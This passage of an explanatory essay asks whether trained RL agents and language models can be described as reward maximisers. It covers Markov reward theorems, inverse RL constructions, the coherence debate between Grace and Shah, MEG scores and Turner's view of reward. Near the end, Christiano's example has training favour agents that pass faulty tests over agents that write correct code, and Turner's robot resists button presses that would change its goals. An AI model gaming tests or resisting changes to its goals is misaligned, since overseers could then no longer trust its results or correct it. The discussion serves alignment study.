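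Pitis proves a general version of this result. Given some standard axioms of rational choice, no Markov reward can combine arbitrary Markov objectives that have different discount factors. If the objectives share a discount factor, a Markov reward can combine them.

### Likely mistakes and unfamiliar environments

Trained agents are rarely optimal, so a useful description of an agent's goal should help predict its mistakes and what it will do when its favourite option isn't available. To do this, the fitted reward must rank the poorer options correctly as well as the best one.

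Suppose a robot puts safety strictly before speed and has three routes through a building:

| Route | Speed score | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 10 | 0 |
| Ramp | 2 | 0 |
| Loading bay | 9 | 1% |

The robot ranks the corridor first, the ramp second and the loading bay last. An observer fits a reward that adds the speed score and subtracts 100 for an accident, so the corridor is worth 10, the ramp 2 and the loading bay 8. This reward correctly predicts that the robot takes the corridor. But when the corridor is closed, the robot takes the ramp, although the reward predicts that it will take the loading bay.

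A penalty of 1,000 fixes this, because the loading bay is then worth 9 − 10 = −1. But suppose the chance of an accident in another building's loading bay is only 0.01%. The loading bay is now worth 8.9, and the prediction is wrong again. The observer would need a penalty of more than 70,000 to predict correctly, and any penalty they choose will fail if the risk is small enough.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, analyse priorities like this one. They assume an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. This violates the continuity axiom, because no gamble between the corridor and an accident is exactly as good as the ramp. The agent's preferences then need a utility with two numbers. The probability of staying safe determines the first. The expected utility of the safe outcomes determines the second, which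 matters only when two gambles tie on the first.

A result in the same paper limits the reach of this example. With suitable discounting, an agent with strict priorities always has an optimal policy that is stationary and never randomises. The theorems on Markov reward show that any such policy is optimal for some Markov reward. So if the robot acts optimally in a single known building, a Markov reward can describe what it does, and the description fails only when the robot makes mistakes or the building changes. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary reward may be enough in a known, fixed environment, and that goals which allow no trade-offs may be less common in practice.

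A change of environment is also a problem for the reward description if an agent keeps its options open, for instance by avoiding any room it couldn't get back out of. As in the two mazes with the locking door, penalties that an observer fits in one building are useless in another where different doors lock. The observer could work out new penalties only by knowing the agent's rule and checking every door, and would then be using the rule to predict the agent's behaviour. Skalse and Abate point out that designers have good reason to want agents like this. An agent trained in a simulation may underestimate real dangers, so it's safer if it avoids both dangerous states and states that could quickly lead to them.

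### Limits, gambles and goals that resist comparison

Memory solves the problem with the eat-and-drink agent. But some preferences violate the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, which both Markov and history-based rewards require, so neither kind of reward can reproduce all of these preferences.

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue that animals have preferences like this. They concede that having several drives isn't enough, since a fixed formula can combine the drives into one number and the state can record which drive matters most at the moment. But an animal dies if its temperature or energy leaves a certain range. They therefore think a drive works less like a quantity to maximise than a minimum to satisfy. One of their examples is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a budget.

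For instance, suppose foraging brings 10 units of food a day with a 2% risk of death, while staying at home brings no food and no risk. An animal with a risk budget of 1% a day forages half the time. If a reward subtracts a penalty λ for death, foraging is worth 10 − 0.02λ and staying at home is worth 0. The animal should always forage if λ is below 500 and never if it is above 500. At exactly 500 it is indifferent, so, as with eating and drinking, the only reward that makes the animal's behaviour optimal makes every alternative optimal too.

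Doubling the food would test whether an animal has a fixed budget for the risk of death or just assigns death a very large penalty. An animal with a budget would still forage half the time, while one with a penalty of, say, 700 would switch from never foraging to always foraging.

Attitudes to risk can also violate the independence axiom. Abel and colleagues, in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, refer to a paradox that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In a standard version, people choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. But when the choice is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, many of the same people take the second option. Let u₀, u₁ and u₅ be the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. The two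 choices then imply

0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀ and 0.11u₁ < 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀,

which is a contradiction. So no utility function whose expected value people maximise can explain both choices.

The main concern in *Three Dogmas*, however, is the completeness axiom, which requires that any two options be comparable. Drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang, Abel and colleagues suggest that happiness and justice may be incomparable, and that a walk on the beach and a breakfast may have no common unit. A stick can be longer or heavier than a billiard ball, but it can't be "greater" overall. A designer who writes a reward function has to value all such goods on the same scale.

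This objection is harder to apply to an agent's behaviour, because an agent that has to choose will choose something even if it can't compare the options. Philosophers distinguish incomparability from indifference by improving one option slightly. If an agent is indifferent between the walk and the breakfast, adding a good coffee should make it choose the breakfast. If the two are incomparable, the coffee may make no difference. But the coffee might also make no difference to an agent that chooses carelessly, so an observer would need many trials to tell incomparability from carelessness.

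Hamidi and Deacon also claim that completeness fails in living things, because evolution fills separate niches with organisms that nobody can rank against each other, such as grass and grasshoppers. This seems weaker than their argument about risk budgets, because a grasshopper might be able to rank all its own options even if nobody can rank it against grass.

An agent's preferences can also form a cycle, where it picks A over B, B over C and C over A. *LEMUR* (2026), a paper on learning several rewards from people's preferences, treats this as a separate problem from having several objectives. An agent can have many objectives without any cycles, and a cycle rules out a utility function no matter how many objectives the agent has.

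### One number or several

The dispute over whether a single number is enough became more direct in 2021. In *Reward is enough*, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving to maximise reward. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that a reward needs several components, one for each objective.

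Silver's group had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk. They also regarded learning with several objectives as a special case, which a solution to the general problem would cover. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with only one entry. They also point out that weighted combinations can't select every reasonable compromise. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. With weights w and 1 − w, the third policy always scores 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5. An agent that chooses the third policy because it does fairly well on both objectives isn't maximising any such weighted sum.

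Vamplew and colleagues take much of their evidence from animals. Evolution selects for reproduction, but it has produced organisms with separate drives such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. An animal must respond to pain immediately, but it can go hungry for hours or days. In the brain region that seems to compare options, food has a higher value when the animal is hungry. Vamplew and colleagues conclude that biological intelligence has no single objective.

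However, changing values are compatible with a Markov reward if the state includes hunger, because the reward for eating can then be higher when the agent is hungry. The group's remark about squirrels is more relevant to prediction. They argue that even if we can interpret a squirrel as maximising a single reward for survival, this doesn't help us understand the mechanisms behind that reward. To predict whether the squirrel will eat or hide, an observer needs to know about its hunger and fear.

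Abel and Ho are more conciliatory and treat reward as one of several languages for goals. They compare eleven such languages and rate eight as more expressive than Markov reward. These eight include constraints, strict priorities, "satisficing" (settling for an option that is good enough) and temporal logic, which can directly state a goal such as "visit the side room, then go through the door". This matters for the internal-goal reading because an agent could represent a goal in one of these forms and contain nothing that resembles a Markov reward. But Abel and Ho compare languages that researchers use to write goals down, and they don't establish which of these, if any, a trained network uses.

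### From tasks to trained agents

In *The Reward Hypothesis is False* (2022), Skalse and Abate claim to have disproved the reward hypothesis with tasks that are natural and easy to describe. Their discussion of reward learning, in which an algorithm infers a reward from someone's choices or demonstrations, is closer to the question of describing agents. Most such algorithms fit a Markov reward, and Skalse and Abate conclude that the algorithms' models will be misspecified in many situations. An observer who fits a Markov reward to a trained agent would also have a misspecified model if the agent has a disposition that no Markov reward can express. Skalse and Abate leave the size of the resulting errors to future work, so a misspecified reward might still predict most of what an agent does.

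A Markov reward can describe an agent that has learned a task even when no Markov reward expresses the task itself. For example, no Markov reward expresses the two-state task of choosing each action exactly once. But an agent that learns this task may settle on just one of the two acceptable policies, and a Markov reward can make that policy strictly best.

The argument therefore also needs the premise that the agent's own choices, across different histories or environments, follow a pattern that no Markov reward can produce. Some of these patterns require memory. An agent that receives only the current state and stores nothing can't count its meals, so the eat-and-drink example applies only to agents with some form of memory. Strict priorities don't require memory, but an observer may have to watch the agent in several environments to detect them.

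The premise is most plausible for agents that designers train to have such dispositions. Algorithms for strict priorities and constraints already exist. The method in *LEMUR* learns a separate reward from each of several teachers, and one experiment in the paper combines these rewards with a non-linear formula. Pitis argues for agents of this kind with the example of a household robot that serves two people who differ in how patient they are. But his argument is about how the robot should behave, so it describes how trained robots actually behave only if the training succeeds.

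Most reinforcement learning uses a single reward, so the premise needs a different defence there. Vamplew and colleagues suggest that an agent trained on one reward might still develop several internal rewards, as animals did under evolution. For example, it might come to value events that tend to precede its main reward, because they provide quicker feedback. They think it more practical, though, to build in several objectives from the start. Even if an agent did develop several rewards, it could add them up, and the sum would be a single Markov reward as long as each component was Markov and they shared a discount factor. The premise requires the agent to combine them in some other way, for instance by always pursuing whichever objective is furthest behind.

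Hamidi and Deacon argue for the premise most directly, but their argument is about living things. It depends on the limits an organism must stay within to survive, and an artificial agent may have no comparable limits. They contrast the two themselves, writing that an RL agent which gets its reward function from an engineer can hardly be said to have agency of its own.

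## The case that a suitable reward can always be found, and the charge that it is empty

An observer who wants to keep calling an agent a reward maximiser can get around the theorems by choosing the reward after watching the agent, adding memory to the state, letting the reward depend on the whole history, or changing what counts as maximising. If all of these moves are allowed, a suitable reward exists for almost any agent. Critics object that we learn almost nothing about a particular agent from a description that fits almost any agent.

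### Rewarding whatever the agent does

The simplest construction works for any stationary policy π that never randomises. In each state, it gives a reward of +1 for the action that the policy takes and −1 for every other action:

R(s, a) = +1 if a = π(s), and −1 otherwise.

An agent that follows π earns +1 at every step, so its return is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 with γ = 0.9. A single departure lowers the return by 2, discounted by how late it comes. An agent that departs only at the first step earns 8, and one that departs only at the third earns 10 − 2 × 0.81 = 8.38. None of this depends on the transition function, so the reward works whatever the actions lead to.

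Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a similar construction, with a positive reward for the agent's own action and 0 for the rest. They also point out a simpler trick: a constant reward makes every action optimal, including the ones the agent takes.

In a maze with 20 squares and four possible moves in each, the table of rewards has 80 entries. The observer has to know which move the agent makes in every square to fill it in, and anyone who has the finished table can read those 20 moves off it. So the table only restates the policy, and it's no help in a new maze with different squares.

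### Adding memory to the state

The agent that does whichever of eating and drinking it has done less often has no useful Markov reward when its environment has a single state. But the observer can add a tally d to the state, equal to the number of meals so far minus the number of drinks. The agent eats when d is 0 or less and drinks when d is above 0. Its policy is now stationary, so the +1/−1 table makes it strictly best.

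With the tally in the state, there is also a much shorter reward:

R = −|d′ − ½|,

where d′ is the tally after the action. At a tally of 0, eating moves it to 1 and costs 0.5, while drinking moves it to −1 and costs 1.5. The best plan from any tally is to get back to 0 or 1 as fast as possible and stay there. If someone makes the agent eat three times at the start, this reward predicts three drinks and then alternation, which is what the agent does. An observer could make this prediction without ever having seen the agent at a tally of 3.

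The prediction depends on what the observer includes in the state. If they add only the agent's last action and give reward for alternating between meals and drinks, they fit its undisturbed behaviour equally well. But this reward wrongly predicts that, after three forced meals, the agent will have one drink and then another meal. The behaviour the observer has already seen can't show which choice of state is right.

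If the state is the whole history, every policy that never randomises is stationary, so the +1/−1 construction covers all such policies. But this requires many more states. Across its first ten choices, the eat-and-drink agent could have any of 1,023 histories when it chooses, compared with 19 tallies.

### Paying for changes in utility

An observer may start from an agent's preferences instead of its behaviour. If those preferences satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, the observer can always use Bowling and colleagues' history-based reward, which equals the change in utility at each step.

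This handles the two-step version of the task that requires each of two actions exactly once. Let the utility be 1 for a₁ followed by a₂ or a₂ followed by a₁, and 0 for every other history. The reward is then always 0 at the first step, and at the second step it is 1 if the action differs from the first and 0 otherwise. No Markov reward over the original two states can do this.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh explain that the four axioms alone treat each trajectory as a separate item and allow any ranking of them. An observer who assumes only these axioms therefore cannot infer from which of two futures the agent prefers after one past which it prefers after another.

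The utility function also needs a separate number for each trajectory, whereas memoryless preferences need only two for each transition, a reward and a multiplier. The two-state environment has four possible transitions, so eight numbers are enough for memoryless preferences. Without memorylessness, each of the 1,024 possible ten-step trajectories needs its own number.

### A reward for agents that randomise

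None of these constructions makes randomising strictly best, because a mixture of actions can at most tie with the best single action. A common variation on reinforcement learning removes this limit by paying the agent for being unpredictable. The agent maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ [r(sₜ, aₜ) − α log π(aₜ | sₜ)].

The second term is an entropy bonus, which is larger for actions the agent rarely takes. The positive number α sets its weight.

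Cao and colleagues prove that if a stationary policy gives every action some probability, there is a reward for which exactly this policy is optimal. The simplest such reward is

r(s, a) = α log π(a | s).

To see why, let V(s) be the soft value of a state, the highest expected total of rewards and bonuses that the agent can get from there. Let Q(s, a) be the reward for an action plus the discounted soft value of what follows. Two standard equations connect these quantities to the optimal policy π*:

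- V(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/α)
- π*(a | s) = exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)]/α)

The argument then takes four steps:

1. Guess that V is zero in every state.
2. The future then contributes nothing to Q, so Q(s, a) = r(s, a) = α log π(a | s).
3. Put this into the first equation. It gives V(s) = α log Σₐ π(a | s) = α log 1 = 0, because the probabilities add up to 1. The guess is therefore consistent, and Cao and colleagues' proof shows that no other solution exists when γ is below 1.
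4. Put Q and V into the second equation. It gives π*(a | s) = π(a | s), so the agent's own policy is optimal.

With α = 1, the mouse that moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8 has rewards of log 0.8 ≈ −0.22 for moving towards the cheese and log 0.2 ≈ −1.61 for moving away. Its average reward is −0.50 and its average bonus is 0.50, so its total is 0. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese gets −0.22 and no bonus. One that moves each way half the time has an average reward of −0.92 and a bonus of 0.69, for a total of about −0.22. Moving towards the cheese 80% of the time is strictly best, but without the bonus the same rewards would make it best to do so every time.

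This reward describes an agent with nothing to plan for, because every future state has the same soft value. According to Cao and colleagues, many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly assume short-sighted agents of this kind. (They also show that the same policy is compatible with any other soft value function, each with a reward of its own.)

### Language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. We can treat the whole preceding text as the state and the next token as the action. A Markov reward can then depend on everything written so far, so the restriction rules out very little. For example, a reward for mentioning each of two topics exactly once is Markov. If the text grows too long for the model to take in and the state leaves out part of it, the model can't act on that part either.

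Language models normally give every possible token some probability, so the entropy construction applies to them too. Cao and colleagues show that it also works over a fixed number of steps, which suits replies of limited length. With α = 1, each token's reward is the logarithm of its probability. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 have rewards of −0.69, −0.22 and −1.39. The total, −2.30, is the logarithm of 0.1, the probability of the whole reply.

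So every language model that samples from its own probabilities perfectly maximises this reward plus the entropy bonus, even an untrained model that produces gibberish. Maximising some reward of this kind therefore doesn't distinguish a trained model from an untrained one.

The reward is also no easier to work out than the behaviour. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens, so nobody could write the rewards in a table. An observer would have to run the model and read off its probabilities, which already predict the next token. More generally, *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an entropy-regularised policy is a probability distribution over actions for each state, so inferring its reward is closely related to estimating those probabilities.

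Making the state larger doesn't remove the limits that come from the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Suppose a model always makes the two choices in Allais's paradox, which no utility function for money can explain. A reward for tokens can fit them, because the two questions are different texts and the reward can be higher for a different answer after each. But this reward no longer represents the value of money, and it doesn't predict what the model would choose from a third pair of gambles.

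### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised the charge of emptiness in a debate about whether advanced AI would pursue goals. Some had argued that a highly intelligent agent would satisfy the axioms of rational choice, so it would maximise expected utility and therefore pursue goals, perhaps dangerously.

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs Shah's answer using the example of a creature that lies twitching on the ground. Like Hubinger and colleagues' bottle cap, the creature perfectly maximises a utility that is 1 for whatever it does and 0 otherwise. In Grace's version, the utility depends on what the creature does after each complete history. Such a utility can be constructed for any behaviour, so learning that an agent maximises expected utility doesn't rule out any behaviour or give us reason to think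 that the agent pursues goals in the ordinary sense.

The argument depends on assigning utility to whole histories. Grace illustrates this with someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The trip would be a waste of money if only their final location and bank balance mattered, but it makes sense if the history matters and they wanted to spend some time in Paris.

Shah's argument seems decisive against the as-if reading when the observer may use any reward. It is weaker against the predictive reading, because a compact reward can make false predictions. For example, the reward −|d′ − ½| for the eat-and-drink agent would be wrong if the agent ate again after three forced meals.

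### Preferences inside the agent

Grace accepts that any behaviour is compatible with some utility function, but she thinks the axioms can still make some behaviours more likely than others. She also thinks that whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not only on whether an outsider can make sense of its behaviour. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying sitting there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are stationary, but only the second couple has a conflict to resolve, so we should expect their car to move eventually.

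Her example of an artificial agent is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it had for $5. An observer could say that the assistant likes this exact sequence of purchases. If it instead wants gym access and money, and weighs them inconsistently from one choice to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards and so has a reason to change.

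Grace expects such changes to leave an agent with similar but less conflicted preferences. For instance, an agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red ball might settle on twelve. It is unlikely to start valuing one elaborate sequence of trades for its own sake. If Grace is right, pressure towards coherence would tend to make agents more goal-directed.

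Shah replied in the comments on Grace's post on the forum LessWrong that the argument works for an agent that cares about fairly simple things, but that this assumes goal-directedness from the start. Grace then distinguished between weak goals, where an agent has some drive towards something at least sometimes, and strong goals, where it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah agreed that coherence could push an agent from weak goals to strong ones, but he doubted the step from being intelligent to having weak goals at all.

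Grace's later summary, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021), which Shah approved, sets further conditions. The agent has to be able to detect its inconsistency, lose enough from it to make it a priority, want to fix it, and be able to alter its own preferences, though its designers might alter them instead. The summary adds that the pressure may often be too weak to matter.

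Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, raised a different problem in the same comments. Grace's reply depends on preferences inside the agent, but Ngo thinks nobody can yet say what these are in a real agent without relying on its behaviour. He compared utility to a character's health points in a computer game. These are well defined in the game, where a character dies at zero, but they wouldn't help a doctor design an artificial liver. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a theory of health points could still be valuable if it helped doctors decide whom to treat first, and Ngo agreed that this would be useful.

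The exchange suggests that a reward could predict an agent's choices well and still be a poor guide to what happens inside it. So Grace's argument supports the internal-goal reading only if there is separate evidence of preferences inside the agent. A reward that an observer constructs from behaviour doesn't provide that evidence.

### Preferring short descriptions

Shah's argument treats all utility functions alike. Another reply is that we should describe something as a maximiser only if doing so is an efficient way to predict its behaviour. This is close to Dennett's *intentional stance*, his view of when we may ascribe goals.

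To predict the twitching creature, we could write a program that prints "twitch" again and again. A program that modelled the world, worked out the consequences of every possible twitch and chose the one with a utility of 1 would be much longer and no more accurate. A chess program, by contrast, is usually easier to predict by asking which move would help it win than by tracing its code by hand.

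The maze agent that goes to red objects illustrates the comparison. Suppose that a program that plans a route to the nearest red object takes 150 bits. A table of the agent's moves takes 2 bits per square, because there are four possible moves, so a maze of 20 squares takes 40 bits. The table is shorter for one maze, but the planning program is shorter for four different mazes, where the table takes 160 bits, and for ten, where it takes 400. A program that uses the +1/−1 reward is always longer than the table, because it must contain both the table's contents and a planner.

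Laurent Orseau and colleagues developed a statistical test along these lines in *Agents and Devices* (2018). As MacDermott and colleagues describe it, the test estimates the probability that a system is a goal-directed agent and not "just a device". It assumes that an agent takes the best action except for occasional random ones, and it gives more prior weight to utility functions that a short program can compute. Under a prior of this kind, each extra bit of program length roughly halves the weight, so a utility function that needs 10 more bits ends up equally probable only if it makes the observed behaviour about 1,000 times more likely.

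Preferring short descriptions has its own problems. A program's length depends on the programming language. Changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters with plenty of data but could easily reverse a comparison between 150 bits and 160. Efficiency can also depend on who is predicting. People with little technical knowledge may predict their laptop's behaviour best by imagining that it wants something, but that reflects what they know more than how the laptop works.

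### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues' measure, which they call *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), compares a utility function's predictions with random guessing instead. For a policy π and a utility function U in a Markov decision process, the definition is equivalent to

MEG(π) = max over β of E[Σₜ (log π_β(aₜ | sₜ) − log(1/|A|))].

|A| is the number of available actions, and the average is taken over the agent's actual behaviour. π_β is the policy of a hypothetical agent that pursues U with a degree of competence β. When β is above 0, this is the agent with an entropy bonus of weight 1/β. It acts at random when β is 0 and comes closer to perfect optimisation as β grows. When β is negative, the agent tries to minimise U.

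For the mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, with utilities of 1 and −1, the best fit is β = log 2 ≈ 0.69, which gives a predicted probability of moving towards the cheese of 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. Doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves the score unchanged. If β were fixed at 1, doubling them would raise the average log-probability for a mouse that always goes to the cheese from −0.13 to −0.018, as if the mouse had become more goal-directed.

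The score depends heavily on what the utility function is about. If a mouse always goes left and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the mouse finds it half the time. The best fit for a utility based on cheese is therefore β = 0, which gives a score of 0. But a utility of 1 for moving left and −1 for moving right predicts every move, so the score is log 2 ≈ 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

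This is the +1/−1 construction again. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any policy that never randomises gets the maximum score if the utility function can depend freely on the agent's own actions. They avoid this by basing the utility on other variables, such as the states of the environment. That isn't enough for a language model whose state is the text, because the text contains all its actions. They accordingly say that measuring a model's goal-directedness towards its own output wouldn't be very insightful. An observer could instead base the utility on something the text affects, such as whether a program written by the model passes its tests.

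The group tested MEG in a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes blows it upwards. Reaching the goal gives +10, falling off the cliff −10 and every other square −1. As the researchers made the agent choose at random more often, its MEG score fell towards zero, both with the true reward and when a neural network searched for the utility function that fitted best.

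A second experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four, and measured optimal agents at each size. The score for the true reward fell as the goal grew, because more policies do well on an easy task. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed higher than that, because the agents went to the nearest goal squares and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted their moves better. An agent can therefore be optimal for one reward while another predicts its behaviour better, even in the environment where it trained.

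Calculating MEG also requires running various policies in the environment, so recordings of an agent's behaviour aren't enough. The calculation may be impractical in large environments, and a search with a neural network may miss the best utility function, so its result is only a lower bound. The score can also be misleadingly low if researchers don't think to measure what the agent pursues.

The score also covers only situations that the agent encounters. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if different first actions lead them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that testing how behaviour changes under interventions might separate true goals from ones that only fit familiar situations, but they leave this for later work.

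### What a larger class of rewards costs

Each way around the theorems enlarges the set of behaviours that some reward can make optimal. The eat-and-drink agent shows how quickly that set grows. The table below covers the agent's first ten actions and allows for someone forcing it to eat or drink at any point. The last column counts the states the agent never visits if nobody intervenes and it alternates for all ten actions.

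| What the state records | Possible states | Policies that some reward makes strictly best | States not visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Last action | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Tally of meals and drinks | 19 | 524,288 | 17 |
| Whole history | 1,023 | about 10³⁰⁸ | 1,013 |

If the state records none of the agent's history, the agent's behaviour refutes the description, because the agent neither always eats nor always drinks. Any deterministic policy is consistent with the description if the state records the whole history. But the agent's ten actions then place no constraint on the reward in 1,013 of the 1,023 states, so the description makes no prediction for those states.

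The tally also leaves 17 states open if its reward can be any table of numbers. The formula −|d′ − ½| makes predictions in those states because it applies one short rule to every tally. So an observer can add memory without losing predictive content if they also restrict the form of the reward.

The claim also regains some content if the same reward must fit an agent's behaviour in more than one environment. Cao and colleagues want such a reward so that they can predict what agents will do when circumstances change. They cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued that people's decision rules change when the government changes its policy.

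In a maze with 20 squares and four moves, a randomised policy has 60 free probabilities and a Markov reward has 80 entries, so with an entropy bonus some reward always fits the policy. A policy for a second maze, with the same squares but different walls, adds another 60 probabilities. The same 80 entries must now fit 120 probabilities, which is impossible for most pairs of policies. Cao and colleagues' theorem about two sufficiently different environments therefore allows for the case where no common reward exists.

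If an agent fails this test, the observer can still describe it as a reward maximiser by recording in the state which maze it is in. The reward can then differ between the two mazes, and some reward will fit the agent's behaviour in both. But the observer could not use that reward to predict what the agent does in a third maze.

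## Whether reward becomes an agent's goal or only shapes it

An observer constructs a fitted reward after watching an agent, but the training reward came first and helped shape the agent. A natural way to defend the phrase "reward maximiser" is therefore to claim that trained agents pursue the reward that trained them. Some researchers think that reward shapes an agent's habits and goals without becoming one of those goals, while others expect a capable agent to end up pursuing the reward itself.

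### Three claims about reward

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is a widely discussed argument that reward only shapes an agent. Turner later separated three claims in it:

- Reward is not an agent's goal by definition.
- In realistic settings, reward functions do not represent goals.
- Reinforcement learning will not produce systems that mainly pursue the reward signal.

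One example is enough to show that reward isn't by definition an agent's goal. The maze agent that follows the left-hand wall and steps into anything red earns plenty of reward without having any goal. Turner makes this claim against textbooks and surveys that describe RL agents as trying to maximise reward, and he writes that he held this view himself even after a doctorate on RL theory. The claim is modest, because most capable agents might still in fact pursue reward.

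Turner thinks of a reward as a schedule of reinforcement that builds certain routines in the agent, so on his view reward functions don't represent goals. He says practitioners usually read a reward as a statement of how good something is, such as having all the rubbish put away. Reward shaping, where designers add rewards to speed up learning, fits Turner's view. Designers might give the maze agent a reward of 0.1 for each step towards the door even though they don't care about the steps themselves.

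This is partly a dispute about words. Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, asked in the comments on Turner's essay what Turner's claim adds. They agree that reward affects behaviour only by changing the agent's parameters, and that it doesn't encode the agent's goal. Someone who accepts this can still call reward an "objective function" and make all the same predictions. The difference matters more for design. Turner advises designers to stop looking for a reward that would be safe to maximise and to ask what kind of thinking a reward would produce.

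Only the prediction about trained systems conflicts directly with the reward-signal reading. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. In the maze, such an agent would go to the switch that raises the reward counter and ignore the door. His definition doesn't require an agent to represent reward explicitly.

### One policy-gradient update

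A note that Turner added in 2023 says that his essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods. These adjust the policy directly and don't learn a model of the environment to plan with. A basic version of the update is

θ ← θ + α Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ).

Here θ denotes the agent's parameters, α the learning rate and Gₜ the return from step t onwards. The last term is the direction of parameter change that makes the chosen action more likely.

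The smallest example has one state and two actions, left and right. The policy consists of two numbers called logits, z_L and z_R, and it goes left with probability

π(L) = exp(z_L) / [exp(z_L) + exp(z_R)].

Both logits start at 0, so this probability is 0.50. Suppose the agent happens to go left and receives a reward of 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and the algorithm subtracts nothing from the reward. The update then works like this:

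1. The gradient of log π(L) is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for z_L and −0.5 for z_R.
2. Multiplying by the learning rate and the reward gives changes of +0.05 and −0.05.
3. The new probability of going left is exp(0.05) / [exp(0.05) + exp(−0.05)] ≈ 0.525.

A reward of 2 would have raised the probability to about 0.550, and a reward of 0 would have left it at 0.50. The reward only scales the update. The policy's input contains no information about reward, so if the designers stopped training and moved the reward to the right, the agent would keep choosing as before.

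It is still fair to say that the training algorithm increases expected reward. If left always gives a reward of 1 and right always gives 0, the average change in z_L for an agent that goes left half the time is 0.025, which is the learning rate times the slope of expected reward (0.1 × 0.25). But an algorithm can increase expected reward and still produce a policy that contains nothing about reward.

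The example supports the claim about definitions, but it is much weaker evidence about what large networks will pursue, because a policy made of two numbers is too simple to have goals. A large network could represent reward, and the same update could strengthen its tendency to act on that representation.

### Why training might favour other goals

Turner uses an example about pizza to explain what he expects in larger networks. You go out with friends after work, notice a pizza shop nearby, pay and take a bite. The taste releases reward in your brain, which makes the thoughts and decisions that led to it more likely in similar situations. Most of those thoughts were about friends, shops and pizza, so the reward strengthens thoughts about those things. If you had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, you would become more inclined to seek reward.

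Turner makes the same argument about a robot whose trainer presses a button when the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Suppose the robot later works out that the button changes its future behaviour. If training has made it care about putting rubbish away, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would make it care about the button and neglect the rubbish. Turner thinks most goals would give an agent a similar reason, though he expects capable agents to have some weaker interest in reward, as many people seem to.

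In November 2022 Turner corrected his essay's claim that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, which he now says isn't true in general of policy-gradient methods. His corrected claim is that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. This weakens the pizza story a little, because the update formula changes whichever parameters affect the action's probability, and some of them may have played only a small part in the decision. The story is a plausible account of what training strengthens, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

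Some theorems guarantee an optimal policy for the training reward, but only under demanding conditions. Turner gives the example of value iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly passes the value of each state back to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world were extremely rewarding, the algorithm would eventually pass its value back to your present location, and the resulting policy would send you to fetch it. A real agent that had to try every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety and neuroscience, made the same point in the comments, saying that perfect exploration would include dropping an anvil on your own head.

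An agent may therefore settle on a goal before it ever gets reward without doing the task. Jacob Cannell objected that if Turner's careful robot can predict how updates will change it, it can also predict reward, and it would be odd for it not to use that ability to get more. Turner replied that people noticed that indulging a vice strengthens it long before anyone knew about reward circuits in the brain. This example shows that an agent can foresee and avoid such changes without caring mainly about reward, but not how often trained agents would.

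### The argument from selection

The simplest argument that reward becomes an agent's goal is that training selects agents for high reward, so we should expect agents that pursue it. Turner replies that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that people pursue reproductive success above all else, since evolution selected them for it. He also points out that selecting for reward is equally selecting for anything that always accompanies it, like the red colour of the doors in the training mazes.

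Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answered that reward and the task rarely coincide so perfectly. Suppose an agent trains on 100 programming problems and earns 1 for each solution that passes automatic tests. In five of the problems, faulty tests reject every correct solution. An agent that only tries to write correct programs earns 95, while one that tries to pass the tests can earn 100, so training would favour the second agent. In Christiano's view, unless reward matches the task perfectly in practice, which he calls an extremely strong condition, incomplete exploration doesn't explain why an agent would learn to care about the task alone.

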